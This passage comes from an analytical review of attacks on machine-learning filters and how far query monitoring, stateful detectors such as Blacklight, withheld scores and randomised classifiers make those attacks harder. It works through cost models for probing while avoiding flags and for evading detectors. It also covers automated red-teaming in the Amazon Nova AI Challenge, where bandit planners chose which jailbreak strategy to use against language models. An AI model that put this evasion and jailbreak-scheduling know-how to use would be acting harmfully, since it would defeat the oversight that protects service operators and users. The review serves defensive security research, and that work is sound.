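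Under these assumptions, c is only 2,400/10, or 240. But an attacker who keeps each account for a week can make 16,800 posts with it, which raises c to 1,680. So c depends on how long the attacker keeps each account as well as on the platform's rules.

Accounts can be the main expense in other attacks too. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), which examines the manipulation of crowdsourced fact-checking, puts account upkeep at $30 of a $30.50 attack. New accounts also may not free the attacker from earlier flags, because a service that links the accounts can count their flags together. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) lists monitoring for coordinated activity among the measures that limit how many queries an attacker can make.

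### Where to split when one answer costs more

Halving is the best search only when both answers cost the same. Suppose that a filter accepts everything below an unknown threshold and flags everything above it. Let G(k) be the largest number of possible thresholds that a searcher can distinguish without ever spending more than k. After an accepted query the searcher has k − 1 left to spend, and after a flagged one k − c, so

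G(k) = G(k − 1) + G(k − c)

The best query divides the remaining candidates in the same proportions as the two terms on the right. For a long search, G grows by a nearly constant factor at each step, and the share x of candidates for which the filter would flag the query settles at the solution of

x = (1 − x)^c

If c = 1, x is 50%, which is ordinary halving. If c = 2, x is 38%. As c rises, the searcher probes closer to the side known to be safe.

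Efraimidis (2010) illustrated the method in *(α, β) Fibonacci Search* with crash tests to find the lowest speed at which a car's airbags open. The speed is between 10 and 20 km/h and is needed to the nearest tenth, so there are 101 candidates. A test costs €500 if the airbags stay closed and €1,500 if they open, so c = 3. Since G(13) = 88 is less than 101 and G(14) = 129 is more, 14 units of €500 are enough, and the worst case is €7,000. The worst case with halving is €9,500.

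The same equation sets a limit on the average cost. Golin and Li (2007), in *More Efficient Algorithms and Analyses for Unequal Letter Cost Prefix-Free Coding*, studied codes whose symbols have different costs, which is mathematically the same problem. For N equally likely thresholds, their lower bound on the average cost of any search is

log₂(N) / log₂( 1/(1 − x) )

Halving costs about log₂(N) · (c + 1)/2. Salmani and colleagues used a simpler split that always puts 1/(c + 1) of the candidates on the flagged side. The table compares the ideal split with theirs for long searches.

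| c | Flagged share, ideal | Flagged share, simple | Saving over halving, ideal | Saving over halving, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 33% | 4% | 3% |
| 5 | 25% | 17% | 18% | 15% |
| 10 | 16% | 9% | 30% | 25% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 60% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.1% | 74% | 65% |

The simple split is somewhat too cautious but achieves most of the possible saving. Salmani and colleagues tested it on 100 images with c = 1,000 and found that halving was about 2.5 times as costly. This is close to the 2.9 that the formula gives for long searches.

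If accepted queries cost almost nothing, the best search moves up one step at a time until the first flag, a limiting case that *Binary Search with Distance-Dependent Costs* (2023) also notes. The one-flag searches of the 2023 study are therefore right when c is extremely high, and halving is right when c = 1. Salmani and colleagues' split covers the values in between.

### Measured gains at different prices

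A better threshold search can only help with the queries used in that search, which make up just 7% of HopSkipJump's queries. The attack uses most of the rest to estimate which direction of change is promising, so Salmani and colleagues also adjusted those queries to reduce how many would be flagged.

They compared how much the original and adapted attacks had to change the picture at equal total cost, where a smaller change is better for the attacker. The table shows how much the adaptation reduced the median change against an image classifier. GeoDA and CGBA are two other decision-based attacks.

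| c | Total cost allowed | SurFree | HopSkipJump | GeoDA | CGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 16% | 5% | 5% larger | 5% |
| 5 | 15,000 | 32% | 14% | 13% | 6% |
| 100 | 150,000 | 27% | 54% | 48% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 250,000 | 57% | 48% | 46% | 38% |

SurFree does not estimate direction, so its whole gain comes from the uneven search. In the other three attacks, the uneven search alone reduced the change by only 2% to 5% when c was 2 or 5, and by 7% to 20% at the higher values of c. These percentages compare the quality of results at a fixed cost, so they do not show how much the cost would fall for the same result.

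Salmani and colleagues also compared their four adapted attacks with the redesigned HopSkipJump at c = 10,000, at c = 100,000, and by number of flags alone. All four did better in each comparison. Avoiding flags can therefore take fewer accepted queries than the 2023 study suggested.

### Can an attacker afford a few hundred flags?

A few hundred flags may be far more than an attacker can trigger before the defender responds. Eykholt and colleagues argued that probing is easy to notice because attacks send many similar queries in quick succession. In their tests, stateful detectors reacted to this similarity, not to flags, and usually caught the attacker within about 6 to 34 queries. Flags can give a defender a further warning. Eykholt and colleagues pointed to login pages, which lock an account after a few wrong passwords and alert the operator. If a content filter treated flags the same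 way, the defender would have time to tighten limits or block the people behind the attack. Reducing the flags from 172 to 79 would then make little difference, because the defender would have reacted long before either total.

Whether the defender reacts depends partly on traffic. Suppose a site receives a million pictures a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or 1,000. Another 79 flags would hardly change that total. They would be conspicuous on one account, but less so if spread over 12, unless the site connects the accounts. Adding accepted queries also lowers an account's share of flagged ones, although a stateful detector may still catch them.

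The cost of a flag also depends on what the operator does with it. Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, describes a case in which flagged queries cost less than accepted ones. Potash was testing language models, not attacking them, when the Chinese developer Moonshot rejected a request containing 1,024 encyclopedia paragraphs without identifying the offending text. Moonshot did not bill for rejected requests, so Potash could cheaply narrow the search to individual paragraphs, which took 105 calls. Because the filter sometimes let blocked text through, Potash trusted a single rejection but trusted an acceptance only after three in a row. Here c is below 1, and the best search would put more than half of the candidates on the flagged side.

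A few dozen flags are therefore probably too many for an attacker if the service counts flags per person and acts on them quickly. They matter much less if the service only blocks the flagged input. An operator can raise c by following up on existing flags, without improving the classifier.

### How long to probe when flags are limited

A failed attack on a content filter is also a flagged query, so attacking without preparation draws flags too. Whether a heavy penalty for flags favours a short probing phase therefore depends on how many flags a probe draws compared with a failed attack.

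Suppose that the attacker can afford F flags in total, that accepted queries are free, and that the filter flags a share f of the probes. After r probes, the attacker has F − f·r flags left. Each success comes with (1 − p)/p failures on average, so the expected number of successes is

(F − f · r) · p(r) / (1 − p(r))

The table applies this to the success curve from the basic model, which starts at 5% and approaches 40%, with F = 100. A probe that the filter rarely flags also reveals less. If the filter flags 5% of probes, each probe provides about 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit if it flags half. The last row therefore assumes that the attacker learns 29% as much from each probe as when half are flagged.

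| Type of probing | Best number of probes | Flags spent on probing | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Half of the probes flagged | 81 | 40 | 19 |
| 5% of the probes flagged | about 630 | 32 | 36 |

An attacker who probes mostly on the accepted side should make almost eight times as many probes, yet will draw fewer flags. If an accepted query counts as a hundredth of a flag instead of nothing, the best number of probes falls to about 560. Probing mostly on the accepted side also becomes worthwhile at a lower flag limit, between two and three flags instead of about seven. An attacker with a single account could therefore have reason to probe cautiously even if the account would not survive a cruder search.

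This calculation assumes that the attacker can reuse what the probes reveal, but the image attacks in both studies start over with each picture. An attacker who doesn't care which picture gets through could submit many different ones with crude changes. If more than one in 80 gets past the filter, this approach triggers fewer flags per success than the redesigned RayS attack did.

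## Query histories and hidden scores: defences that make probing expensive

A content filter that classifies each picture separately cannot distinguish someone who is probing it from someone who posts a lot. An operator can detect probing by keeping a record of earlier queries, because an attacker tends to send many versions of the same picture. The operator can also reveal less in each answer, so that the attacker needs more queries to learn as much. Both measures make information harder to get, but they don't make the classifier itself harder to fool.

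### How a stateful detector works

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) presents a defence for image classifiers that detects the search for an adversarial image rather than the finished image, which had proved very difficult to recognise. A neural network converts each submitted picture into a list of 256 numbers, and pictures that look alike get similar lists. The detector stores the lists for each account. When a new picture arrives, the detector averages its distances from the 50 most similar pictures in the account's history. If the average is below a threshold, the service cancels the account.

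Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of their training pictures if a user submitted them in random order. They ran two published attacks against a classifier of small photographs. Both attacks eventually succeeded every time, but the attacker lost an account about every 51 queries. The detector can't flag anything until it has 50 earlier queries for comparison, so it caught these attacks at almost the first opportunity.

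### Accounts as the budget

If every detection costs the attacker an account, the total cost is

cost = q · Q + a · A

where Q is the number of queries, q the price of each, A the number of accounts lost and a the price of an account. The table uses the price that Chen and colleagues took from Google's image service, $1.50 per 1,000 queries, and two hypothetical account prices.

| Attack | Queries | Accounts lost | Cost at $1 per account | Cost at $10 per account |
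|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 325,200 | 6,377 | $6,865 | $64,258 |
| Boundary | 14,720 | 288 | $310 | $2,902 |
| Best attack adapted to the detector | 13,400 | 97 | $117 | $990 |

If an attacker pays $10 per account and loses one every 51 queries, the lost accounts add about 20 cents to the cost of each query, more than 100 times what Google charged per query.

Chen and colleagues designed the attack in the last row to escape their own detector. It succeeded only 76% of the time, so if failed attempts lose as many accounts as successful ones, each success takes about 128 accounts. Another attack, which relied on a surrogate, lost only 82 accounts per attempt but succeeded 14% of the time, so each success takes about 590 accounts under the same assumption. The adapted attack lost only 12 accounts when the detector compared raw pixels instead of the 256-number lists.

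A detector called SEAT can force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts to copy one model, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023). The attacker only has to do this once, because the copy is reusable. Suppose that the service also closes an account after its first failed attack. An account then yields p/(1 − p) successes on average, where p is the success rate. This is 0.05 at a rate of 5% and 0.67 at 40%. If the copy raises the rate from 5% to 40%, an attacker with 100 accounts can expect about 23 successes by using 65 of them to copy the model first, and about 5 by attacking immediately. With 70 accounts or fewer, attacking immediately is better.

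An attacker who wants to keep a single account can wait for the stored queries to expire. If the service keeps them for 100 hours, Chen and colleagues' best attack would take more than a year. If it keeps each user's last 10,000 queries instead, staying undetected would take about 970,000 queries and cost about $1,500, compared with $20 without a detector. Both estimates favour the attacker by assuming that the attacker knows in advance which queries the detector would flag.

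When a service cancels an account, the attacker also learns something about the detector. Chen and colleagues estimated that an attacker who tests the detector efficiently could learn about 5.6 bits per lost account. If the service delays each ban until the account's query count reaches the next power of two, the attacker learns at most 4.4 bits. But the delay also lets the attacker keep querying after being detected, so a direct attack might need only half as many accounts.

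### Comparing queries across accounts

Chen and colleagues' detector checks each account separately, so an attacker who can get another account can continue the search from there. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with recent queries from all users. Its detector rounds off the pixel values, divides the picture into short overlapping stretches and turns each stretch into a code that is hard to reverse. It keeps a small set of these codes as the picture's fingerprint. If a new fingerprint shares enough codes with an old one, the detector flags the query.

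In tests by Li and colleagues, Blacklight detected most attacks after two to six queries, and the Boundary attack after fewer than 40 on average. It flagged more than 90% of the queries in each attack except Boundary, while Chen and colleagues' older detector flagged less than 2%. Much of this gap comes from the older detector's design. It needs 50 stored queries and clears its history after every detection, so it can flag at most one query in 51.

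A detector that flags most of an attack's queries lets the service respond more mildly. When the service only refused to answer flagged queries, attacks had a success rate of zero against Blacklight and 78% to 100% against the older detector. Opening new accounts does not help the attacker, because the detector recognises the picture whichever account sends it. The attacker has to wait until the service deletes its records, which Li and colleagues suggested doing every day or two.

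### Ordinary traffic that looks like probing

Honest users may also send similar queries. Eykholt and colleagues ran Blacklight on 10,000 small photographs, 4,890 spoken commands and 117,577 photographs of landmarks, and found no false matches, although many of the landmark photographs showed the same places. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, however, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) tested 100 harmless sequences of 50 stills from fixed cameras. With its default settings, Blacklight flagged all 100 in one configuration and 96 in another. Tuning it removed these false alarms but reduced the number of attack sequences it caught from all 100 to 53 and 41 in the two configurations.

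Lee and colleagues added a second test. Their detector first finds groups of at least 15 similar queries. For each query in a group, it then measures the classifier's confidence in the label given to the first query. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so this confidence tends to drift in one direction, whereas it should vary at random between camera stills. The detector flags a group if a standard statistical test finds that the confidence values are correlated over time. In both configurations, it flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of 300 harmless ones.

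In a harder test, Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries of each attack among thousands of harmless pictures. The table gives averages over five attacks. The datasets are CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs, and ImageNet, which contains larger ones.

| Detector | Attack queries caught, CIFAR-10 | Flagged queries that were harmless, CIFAR-10 | Attack queries caught, ImageNet | Flagged queries that were harmless, ImageNet |
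|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The new detector needed an average of 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, so it avoids false alarms partly by waiting longer. The 6% also depends on how common attacks are. If attack queries were ten times rarer and the detector behaved the same way, about 39% of flagged queries would be harmless. Some harmless traffic may also fail the second test. For example, a camera filming an approaching car could produce steadily rising confidence values.

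### A limit on detecting similar queries

Hooda and colleagues mathematically studied the trade-off between catching probes and flagging honest users. Their detector flags any query within a distance τ of an earlier one. The distance it measures between two pictures is between K_L and K_U times the true distance. Let M be the average true distance between two honest queries and α_fp the share of honest queries that the detector flags.

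If τ were very large compared with M, the detector would flag most honest queries. A false-alarm rate of α_fp therefore limits τ to at most K_U · M / (1 − α_fp). The detector can catch a probe only if its true distance from the earlier query, ‖δ‖, is at most τ/K_L. Together these give a ceiling on the detection rate:

α_det ≤ Pr( ‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) · M / (1 − α_fp) )

Accepting more false alarms raises the ceiling, and spreading the probes further apart lowers it. But the ceiling is loose. Increasing false alarms from 0.1% to 10% extends the distance on the right by only 11%. The ceiling also stays close to 100% until the attacker's probes are about as far apart as unrelated images from honest users, so the theorem doesn't rule out a near-perfect detector for attacks that send almost identical images.

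Hooda and colleagues found stronger evidence of the trade-off in experiments with up to a million images. For Blacklight and another detector, a higher detection rate always meant more false alarms. Widely spread probes were harder to catch, but they gave the attacker a poorer estimate of how to change the picture. In the S(r) model, spreading probes out to avoid detection therefore makes p(r) rise more slowly, so the attacker needs a larger budget before probing is worthwhile.

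### What blocking reconnaissance achieves

Eykholt and colleagues, who objected to assuming that reconnaissance requires no resources, also argued that researchers demand near-perfect protection from the model itself and so neglect defences that make probing harder. They counted 21 papers on evasion attacks and four on defences at two leading security conferences in 2023.

To measure what monitoring adds, they repeated their black-box attack on an ordinary and a hardened classifier, this time adding a detector that remembered the last 50 queries. The attacker had to cause a misclassification before the detector raised an alarm. The table shows how many of 100 attempts succeeded, with and without a detector.

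| Detector | Ordinary classifier | Hardened classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Largest pixel difference | 34 | 24 |
| Simple similarity hash | 17 | 8 |
| Blacklight | 24 | 13 |

Without a detector, hardening barely slowed the attacker. With either hash-based detector, it roughly halved the attacker's wins, because each extra query was another chance to get caught.

These attackers took no precautions, but researchers have since designed attacks that beat Blacklight and similar detectors. In Lee and colleagues' ImageNet tests, two such attacks beat Blacklight 35% and 55% of the time, using about 23,000 and 41,000 queries. With no defence, the original versions need roughly 20,000 to 24,000 and 30,000 to 35,000 queries, so Blacklight did little to increase the number of queries that successful attacks needed. Neither attack beat the similarity test in Lee and colleagues' own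 detector within 50,000 queries, but the team tried only 20 images per dataset and did not rule out that an attack with more resources could succeed.

A query history also doesn't help against an attacker who searches offline. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed combining their detector with a classifier trained to resist attacks prepared on a surrogate model. This training reduced the error rate under one such attack from 59% to 16%, but raised the error rate on ordinary pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%. An attacker who will accept any mistake does not need to search. The original classifier was 92% accurate, so about 13 ordinary pictures should be enough to find an error.

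### Scores in e-mail headers

Withholding a model's scores can help where keeping a query history does not, as a 2019 case suggests. Proofpoint, which filters e-mail for other organisations, was adding its spam model's scores to scanned messages' headers, technical lines that most readers never look at. Researchers at Silent Break Security sent a large number of e-mails through the filter and trained a surrogate model on the scores.

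The filter gave each word a numerical score and marked a message as spam if the total was too low, according to AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities. According to the ATLAS entry on the case, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, the researchers used the surrogate offline to find out what influenced the scores, then wrote malicious e-mails that scored better on the real filter.

A verdict of "spam" or "not spam" gives the attacker at most one bit of information, whereas a score with a thousand possible values can give almost ten. An attacker can also train a surrogate on varied, harmless messages, which should not trigger a detector that looks for near-copies. Eykholt and colleagues acknowledged that their monitoring would not stop this approach.

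Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) pointed out that customers commonly used the engine with a second scoring service. An e-mail that did well on a copy of the engine could therefore still fail the complete filter. The surrogate's transfer rate depends on how much of the system the attacker has copied.

Hiding information does not always protect the main target. Eykholt and colleagues examined a published attack on a hospital system that looks for improper access to patient records. The attacker makes one improper request and many others to cover for it. When the attacker had the full access log, all the covering requests and 77% of the improper ones escaped detection. With 30% of the log, 25% of the covering requests and 70% of the improper ones did. The improper request was still likely to succeed, but most of the covering requests would have raised suspicion. Even 30% of a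 week's log was almost 25,000 requests, far more than the roughly 140 that Eykholt and colleagues estimated a doctor would see.

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reported that a staged attack on layered safeguards for language models succeeded 71% of the time with access to the target and 33% without it.

### When to switch between classifiers at random

A service can also make its answers harder to learn from by choosing at random between two classifiers for each query. Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, first proved that if a defender can efficiently learn a classifier from data, an attacker can efficiently learn it from its answers. Randomising puts a lower limit on the copy's error rate. If the two classifiers disagree on a share Δ of inputs, and the service uses the less accurate one with probability p, the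 best copy is wrong at a rate of

Δ · min(p, 1 − p)

When a service switches between two classifiers, the error rate of an attacker's copy is highest if the service uses each classifier half the time. Suppose the classifiers have error rates of 5% and 8% and disagree on 10% of inputs. An even split gives the attacker's copy an error rate of 5%, but raises the service's own error rate to 6.5%, from the 5% it would have using only the better classifier.

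Vorobeychik and Li gave the copy's errors a weight of β and the service's errors a weight of 1 − β. With error rates ε₁ and ε₂, where ε₁ is the higher, an even split is best if

β · Δ > (1 − β) · (ε₁ − ε₂)

If the left side is smaller, the service should always use the more accurate classifier. In the example, the split is worthwhile when β is above about 0.23. Unlike ARMOR's weighted checkpoints at the airport, uneven odds here are never better than both alternatives.

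The best choice also depends on the kind of attack. Against a targeted attack, in which the attacker crafts a single input to defeat one of the classifiers, an even split is always best, but the attack still succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2, or 95% in the example. Accurate classifiers can't disagree often, because at least one must be wrong whenever they do. With error rates of 5% and 8%, Δ is at most 13%, so a targeted attack would succeed at least 93.5% of the time. Against indiscriminate attacks, which Vorobeychik and Li associated with spam, the service should usually use the better classifier alone.

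The protection is smaller still if a failed attempt has little consequence for the attacker, who can resend a blocked message and get another random draw. Vorobeychik and Li also assumed that the attacker had already seen unlimited data, so their results do not show how many extra probes randomising would require.

### What honest users pay

Storage is the smallest burden these defences place on a service. Chen and colleagues calculated that a user who sent the maximum 1,800 queries per minute for 100 hours would fill 5.5 gigabytes, which would cost the service about 14 cents a month to store. Lee and colleagues' detector used less than 26 megabytes and took about five milliseconds per query on ImageNet.

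Privacy is a more serious concern, because the service has to keep some trace of what people submit. Chen and colleagues' detector and Blacklight both store only a reduced version of each picture, which the service can later delete. But deleting records early helps patient attackers. Chen and colleagues estimate that an attacker with one account needs 97 times the storage period, which is 97 days if the service keeps records for one day and 404 days if it keeps them for 100 hours.

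Keeping records may also help operators choose defences. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) inferred a working model of an attacker from recorded attacks, although it could not identify the attacker's characteristics uniquely. Defences based on this model were 90% to 100% as beneficial as those based on full knowledge of the attacker.

Even a low false-alarm rate can affect many people. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of queries at random and the service cancels an account at the first flag, an honest user who sends 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of losing their account. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that a real service might need a lower rate. If the service refuses only the flagged queries, the same user loses one answer on average, but this defence works only if the detector flags most of an attack's queries.

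Comparing queries across accounts could cause further false alarms on a social network, where many people post the same popular picture. The service could ignore exact copies, because an attacker learns nothing new from them, but cropped or compressed versions look more like probes.

Less informative answers affect every user, including those a detector would never flag. An e-mail administrator might use a spam score to see why the filter blocked a legitimate message, and a company might use confidence scores to decide which cases a person should review. A service could show scores only to customers whose identity it has checked. Those customers would keep the information they need, and an attacker would have to pay more for an account that shows scores.

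## The Amazon Nova AI Challenge: 200 unscored conversations before 200 scored ones

Query monitoring and hidden scores make probing harder for an attacker. In 2025, Amazon ran a contest that let attackers probe without penalty, by giving them a fixed number of practice conversations before the scored ones. One attacking team also tested offline how much such practice improved its choice of attacks.

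### Attackers, defenders and scoring

*Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, by Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, describes a contest they organised. Five university teams built automated red teams, which are programs that pose as a user and try to get unsafe output. Five other teams built guarded coding assistants, all starting from the same language model, which Amazon had made for the contest. In each tournament, every attacker had 200 scored conversations with each defender, with up to five prompts and five replies per conversation.

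An attack succeeded if the assistant wrote Python code with a security flaw or helped with a cyberattack. An automatic code checker looked for flaws, and three security experts judged the remaining conversations by majority vote. To discourage attackers from repeating one attack, Amazon multiplied their success rates by a measure of how varied their successful attacks were. It multiplied the defenders' scores by the fourth power of their assistants' usefulness on harmless requests, so an assistant that kept 90% of its usefulness lost about a third of its score.

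The attackers had only black-box access. Amazon also shuffled the teams' labels before each tournament, so attackers did not know which defender they were facing.

### Why Amazon added a probing phase

The first tournament, in January 2025, had no practice conversations. The attacking teams told Amazon that 200 scored conversations gave them too little information to tailor their attacks to each defender. Adding more would have required more human judging, which was slow and expensive, so from the second tournament onwards Amazon let attackers hold 200 unscored conversations with each defender before the scored ones.

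Between the two phases, teams could not adjust their systems or train a model by hand, but the rules allowed programs that automatically changed their behaviour in response to earlier conversations. An attacker could therefore follow an explore-then-commit plan or keep adapting during the scored phase.

Under these rules, an attacker who skips the 200 unscored conversations gets no extra scored ones, and no unscored conversation can lead to a ban. The attacker should therefore use all 200, even if the last hundred reveal very little.

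### What the tournament results leave open

The table combines the results of all 25 match-ups in each tournament, a total of 5,000 scored conversations.

| Tournament | Probes per match-up | Attack success rate | Conversations with flawed code | Conversations with help for a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 31% | 967 | 587 |
| 2 | 200 | 33% | 1,378 | 237 |
| 3 | 200 | 27% | 1,039 | 178 |

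The attack success rate barely changed when Amazon introduced probing, and it fell in the next tournament. Probing may still have helped the attackers, because the defenders had improved in the meantime. According to Sahai and colleagues, the defenders trained their assistants on attacks from earlier tournaments. *Adversarial Arena* (2026), a paper on the same tournament format, describes how both sides receive the labelled conversations after each round.

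Some changes may have made the defenders easier to attack. In the first tournament, one assistant resisted 87% of attacks but kept only 75% of its usefulness, which reduced its final score to 27. The defenders' average usefulness rose from 90% to 97% in the second tournament, and an assistant that refuses fewer harmless requests may also refuse fewer harmful ones.

Attackers' success rates also varied widely around these averages. In the third tournament, the best attacker succeeded in 59% of its conversations and the other four in 19% on average, although all five had the same number of probes. Of that tournament's 1,338 successes, 121 were failures in the defenders' systems rather than unsafe answers, and 119 of those came from a single defender.

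The *RedTWIZ* team, from NOVA University Lisbon, placed fourth of the five attackers in the first tournament with a score of 27.8, second in the next with 34.9, and last in the third with 12.3. Its improvement in the second tournament coincided with the new probing phase, but the team had also gone from four attack strategies to seven and added a program to choose between them. The team eventually finished as runner-up, according to Amazon Science's *Pushing the boundaries of secure AI*.

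Sahai and colleagues saw similar swings in other teams' rankings. They believed that defenders were most likely to train on the most successful attacks from one tournament before the next. An attacker therefore had a reason to save a good attack for a later round, much like the owner of an unknown software flaw in the timing models.

To measure the effect of probing, Amazon could have allowed it in a random half of the match-ups. The organisers instead suggested more frequent tournaments, with rankings based on several results. Penn State's *IST, engineering students competing in global Amazon Nova AI Challenge* lists six rounds and a final for the 2026 contest. More rounds should make the rankings steadier, but they can't isolate the effect of probing if every attacker gets the same number of probes.

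### Seven strategies and four planners

The *RedTWIZ* team's offline test is more informative because the targets did not change. The team attacked three general-purpose models from 2024: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 and Amazon's Nova Pro. These models are old, so the success rates are a poor guide to current models, but the comparison between ways of choosing attacks is still useful.

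Each simulation began with 200 probes spread evenly over seven attack strategies, or 28 to 29 per strategy. A planner then chose a strategy for each of another 200 conversations. The simplest planner continued to spread them evenly and ignored the results. The epsilon-greedy planner chose a random strategy 30% of the time and otherwise used the one with the best record. The other two were Thompson sampling, the method AMEBA uses, and UCB, which picks the strategy with the highest value of

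m + 2 · √( ln(n) / k )

where m is the strategy's success rate so far, k the number of times the attacker has tried it, and n the number of conversations so far. The table shows the success rates in the second set of 200 conversations.

| Planner | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spreading | 78% | 29% | 80% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| UCB | 84% | 65.5% | 87.5% |
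| Thompson sampling | 84% | 70.5% | 87% |

On Claude, adapting roughly doubled the success rate. On the other two models it added between 5 and 7.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance with only 200 conversations per planner. The gap on Llama may be even smaller, because the team reported 156 successes (78%) for even spreading, but the counts for the seven strategies add up to 164 (82%).

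The benefit of adapting depended on how much the strategies' success rates differed. On Llama, six of the seven strategies succeeded between 79% and 93% of the time when the attacker spread the conversations evenly, so choosing among them hardly mattered. On Claude, one strategy succeeded more than 70% of the time and two others about half the time. The overall rate was 29%, so the remaining four must have averaged about 8%.

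Thompson sampling used the best strategy in 198 of its 200 conversations with Claude, and UCB used it in 136. Epsilon-greedy did worse because it kept choosing a strategy at random 30% of the time. If the best strategy succeeds 72% of the time and a random one 29%, epsilon-greedy's expected success rate is 0.7 × 72% + 0.3 × 29%, or about 59%, close to the measured 57%.

UCB spreads its choices more widely than Thompson sampling because its bonus for uncertainty is large at these budgets. After 200 probes, a strategy that the attacker has tried 29 times gets a bonus of about 0.85, so a difference of 0.1 between two success rates has little effect on which strategy UCB picks next. The wider spread did not reduce successes on Nova Pro, where UCB used all seven strategies and had 175 successes, while Thompson sampling used three and had 174. The team chose UCB for the tournaments partly because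 it kept the attacks varied, which Amazon's scoring rewarded.

The bonus helped less when there were more options. In another test on Llama, the team added a second planner to choose among ten topics for most of the strategies. UCB tried the topics almost equally often and succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 84% for spreading attempts evenly and 87.5% for epsilon-greedy.

### Charging the probes to the budget

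The success rates in the table leave out the 200 probes. Suppose an attacker has 400 conversations in total and a probe scores nothing even if it succeeds. An attacker who spreads all 400 evenly can score in every conversation, while one who probes first can score in only 200. The next table assumes that the measured success rates would hold for the larger number of conversations. Its last column also counts successful probes.

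| Target | 400 spread evenly, all scored | 200 unscored probes, then 200 adaptive | The same plan if successful probes count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 312 | 168–170 | 324–326 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 116 | 114–141 | 172–199 |
| Nova Pro | 320 | 170–175 | 330–335 |

On Llama and Nova Pro, the attacker would lose almost half of the possible successes by making the unscored probes. On Claude, probing first yields roughly as many successes as not probing for an attacker using epsilon-greedy, and 25 more for one using Thompson sampling. Probing helps most when the attacker's options differ widely and they do not know which is best.

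A larger budget also makes probing more attractive, as in the basic model. If e is the success rate with even spreading and a the rate with an adaptive planner, 200 unscored probes are worthwhile when the total budget exceeds

200 · a / (a − e)

With Thompson sampling, the threshold is about 340 conversations on Claude, 2,500 on Nova Pro and 2,800 on Llama.

When successful probes count, the attacker gains on all three models, because even a badly chosen probe may succeed. Making 200 probes is therefore more likely to be worthwhile if a successful probe already gives the attacker what they want, as it does for a card fraudster.

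### A shorter probing phase

Amazon's rules fixed the number of probes at 200, which is probably far too many for an attacker whose probes and attacks count toward the same limit. Suppose the best of the seven strategies succeeds against Claude 72% of the time, two others 50% and the remaining four 8%. An attacker with 400 conversations who tries each strategy five times would then pick the best one only about 63% of the time, but would almost always pick one of the top three. They could expect about 230 successes from the remaining 365 conversations, compared with at most 141 from the 200 left after 200 probes.

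Five trials per strategy are enough here because most of the strategies perform so poorly. On Llama, five trials would barely distinguish six strategies with similar success rates, but choosing the wrong one would lower the success rate only slightly.

These calculations assume that the attacker can tell which probes succeeded. In the tournaments, nobody scored the probes, so the *RedTWIZ* team relied on its own judge models. The judge for harmful code was right 88% of the time when it labeled a conversation successful, and it found 75% of the actual successes.

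Errors like these can lead a planner to favour a weaker strategy. In one match-up in the second tournament, the team's planner gave 111 conversations to a strategy that succeeded 25% of the time by Amazon's count, and only 69 to one that succeeded 44% of the time. At those rates, using the second strategy for all 180 conversations would have added about 20 successes to the 60 the team achieved. The judges probably overrated the first strategy, or it happened to do well in the probes. UCB's bonus cannot explain the choice, because it favours strategies with fewer trials.

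The same judges scored the offline test. An adaptive planner tends to choose whatever its judge rewards, so part of its lead over even spreading may come from conversations that the judge wrongly counted as successes.

### The planner nobody tested

All four planners in the offline *RedTWIZ* test started from the same 200 evenly spread probes. None adapted from the first conversation onward, so the results show the value of using feedback but not of a separate probing phase.

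An attacker who adapts from the start would soon stop using the four weak strategies on Claude. If all 400 conversations counted and the attacker already knew the best strategy, they could expect about 288 successes. Probing the strategies evenly and then using Thompson sampling gives 199, so adapting immediately could add at most about 90. On Llama, the most heavily used strategy succeeded 87% of the time over all four runs, which gives about 347 successes, only about 20 more than the existing plans.

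When probes are unscored, as in the contest, the attacker has less reason to favour promising strategies early. It would still help to drop clearly poor strategies, because that leaves more probes for comparing the best ones.

According to another study of attacks on language models, *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), an attacker who tests on a small set of requests can commit to the wrong attack, depending on which requests come first. Bandit methods have guarantees that hold for any order, but adaptation also needs enough data. The method in *Red-Bandit* (2025) outperformed a rival when its budget allowed enough exploration.

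### Prior knowledge instead of probes

An attacker may not need to probe if it knows from earlier experience which attacks tend to work. According to Sahai and colleagues, one team in the Nova contest trained a surrogate model on data from previous tournaments. The winning attacker, Purdue University's PurCL, mapped the range of possible requests offline before exploring each target.

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*, published in October 2026, measured how far such knowledge can replace live feedback. The attacker had 30 published attacks and could make up to five attempts at each of 100 harmful requests, stopping at the first success. The past success rates came from tests on 50 other requests. The study compared four schedulers, which set the order of the attacks.

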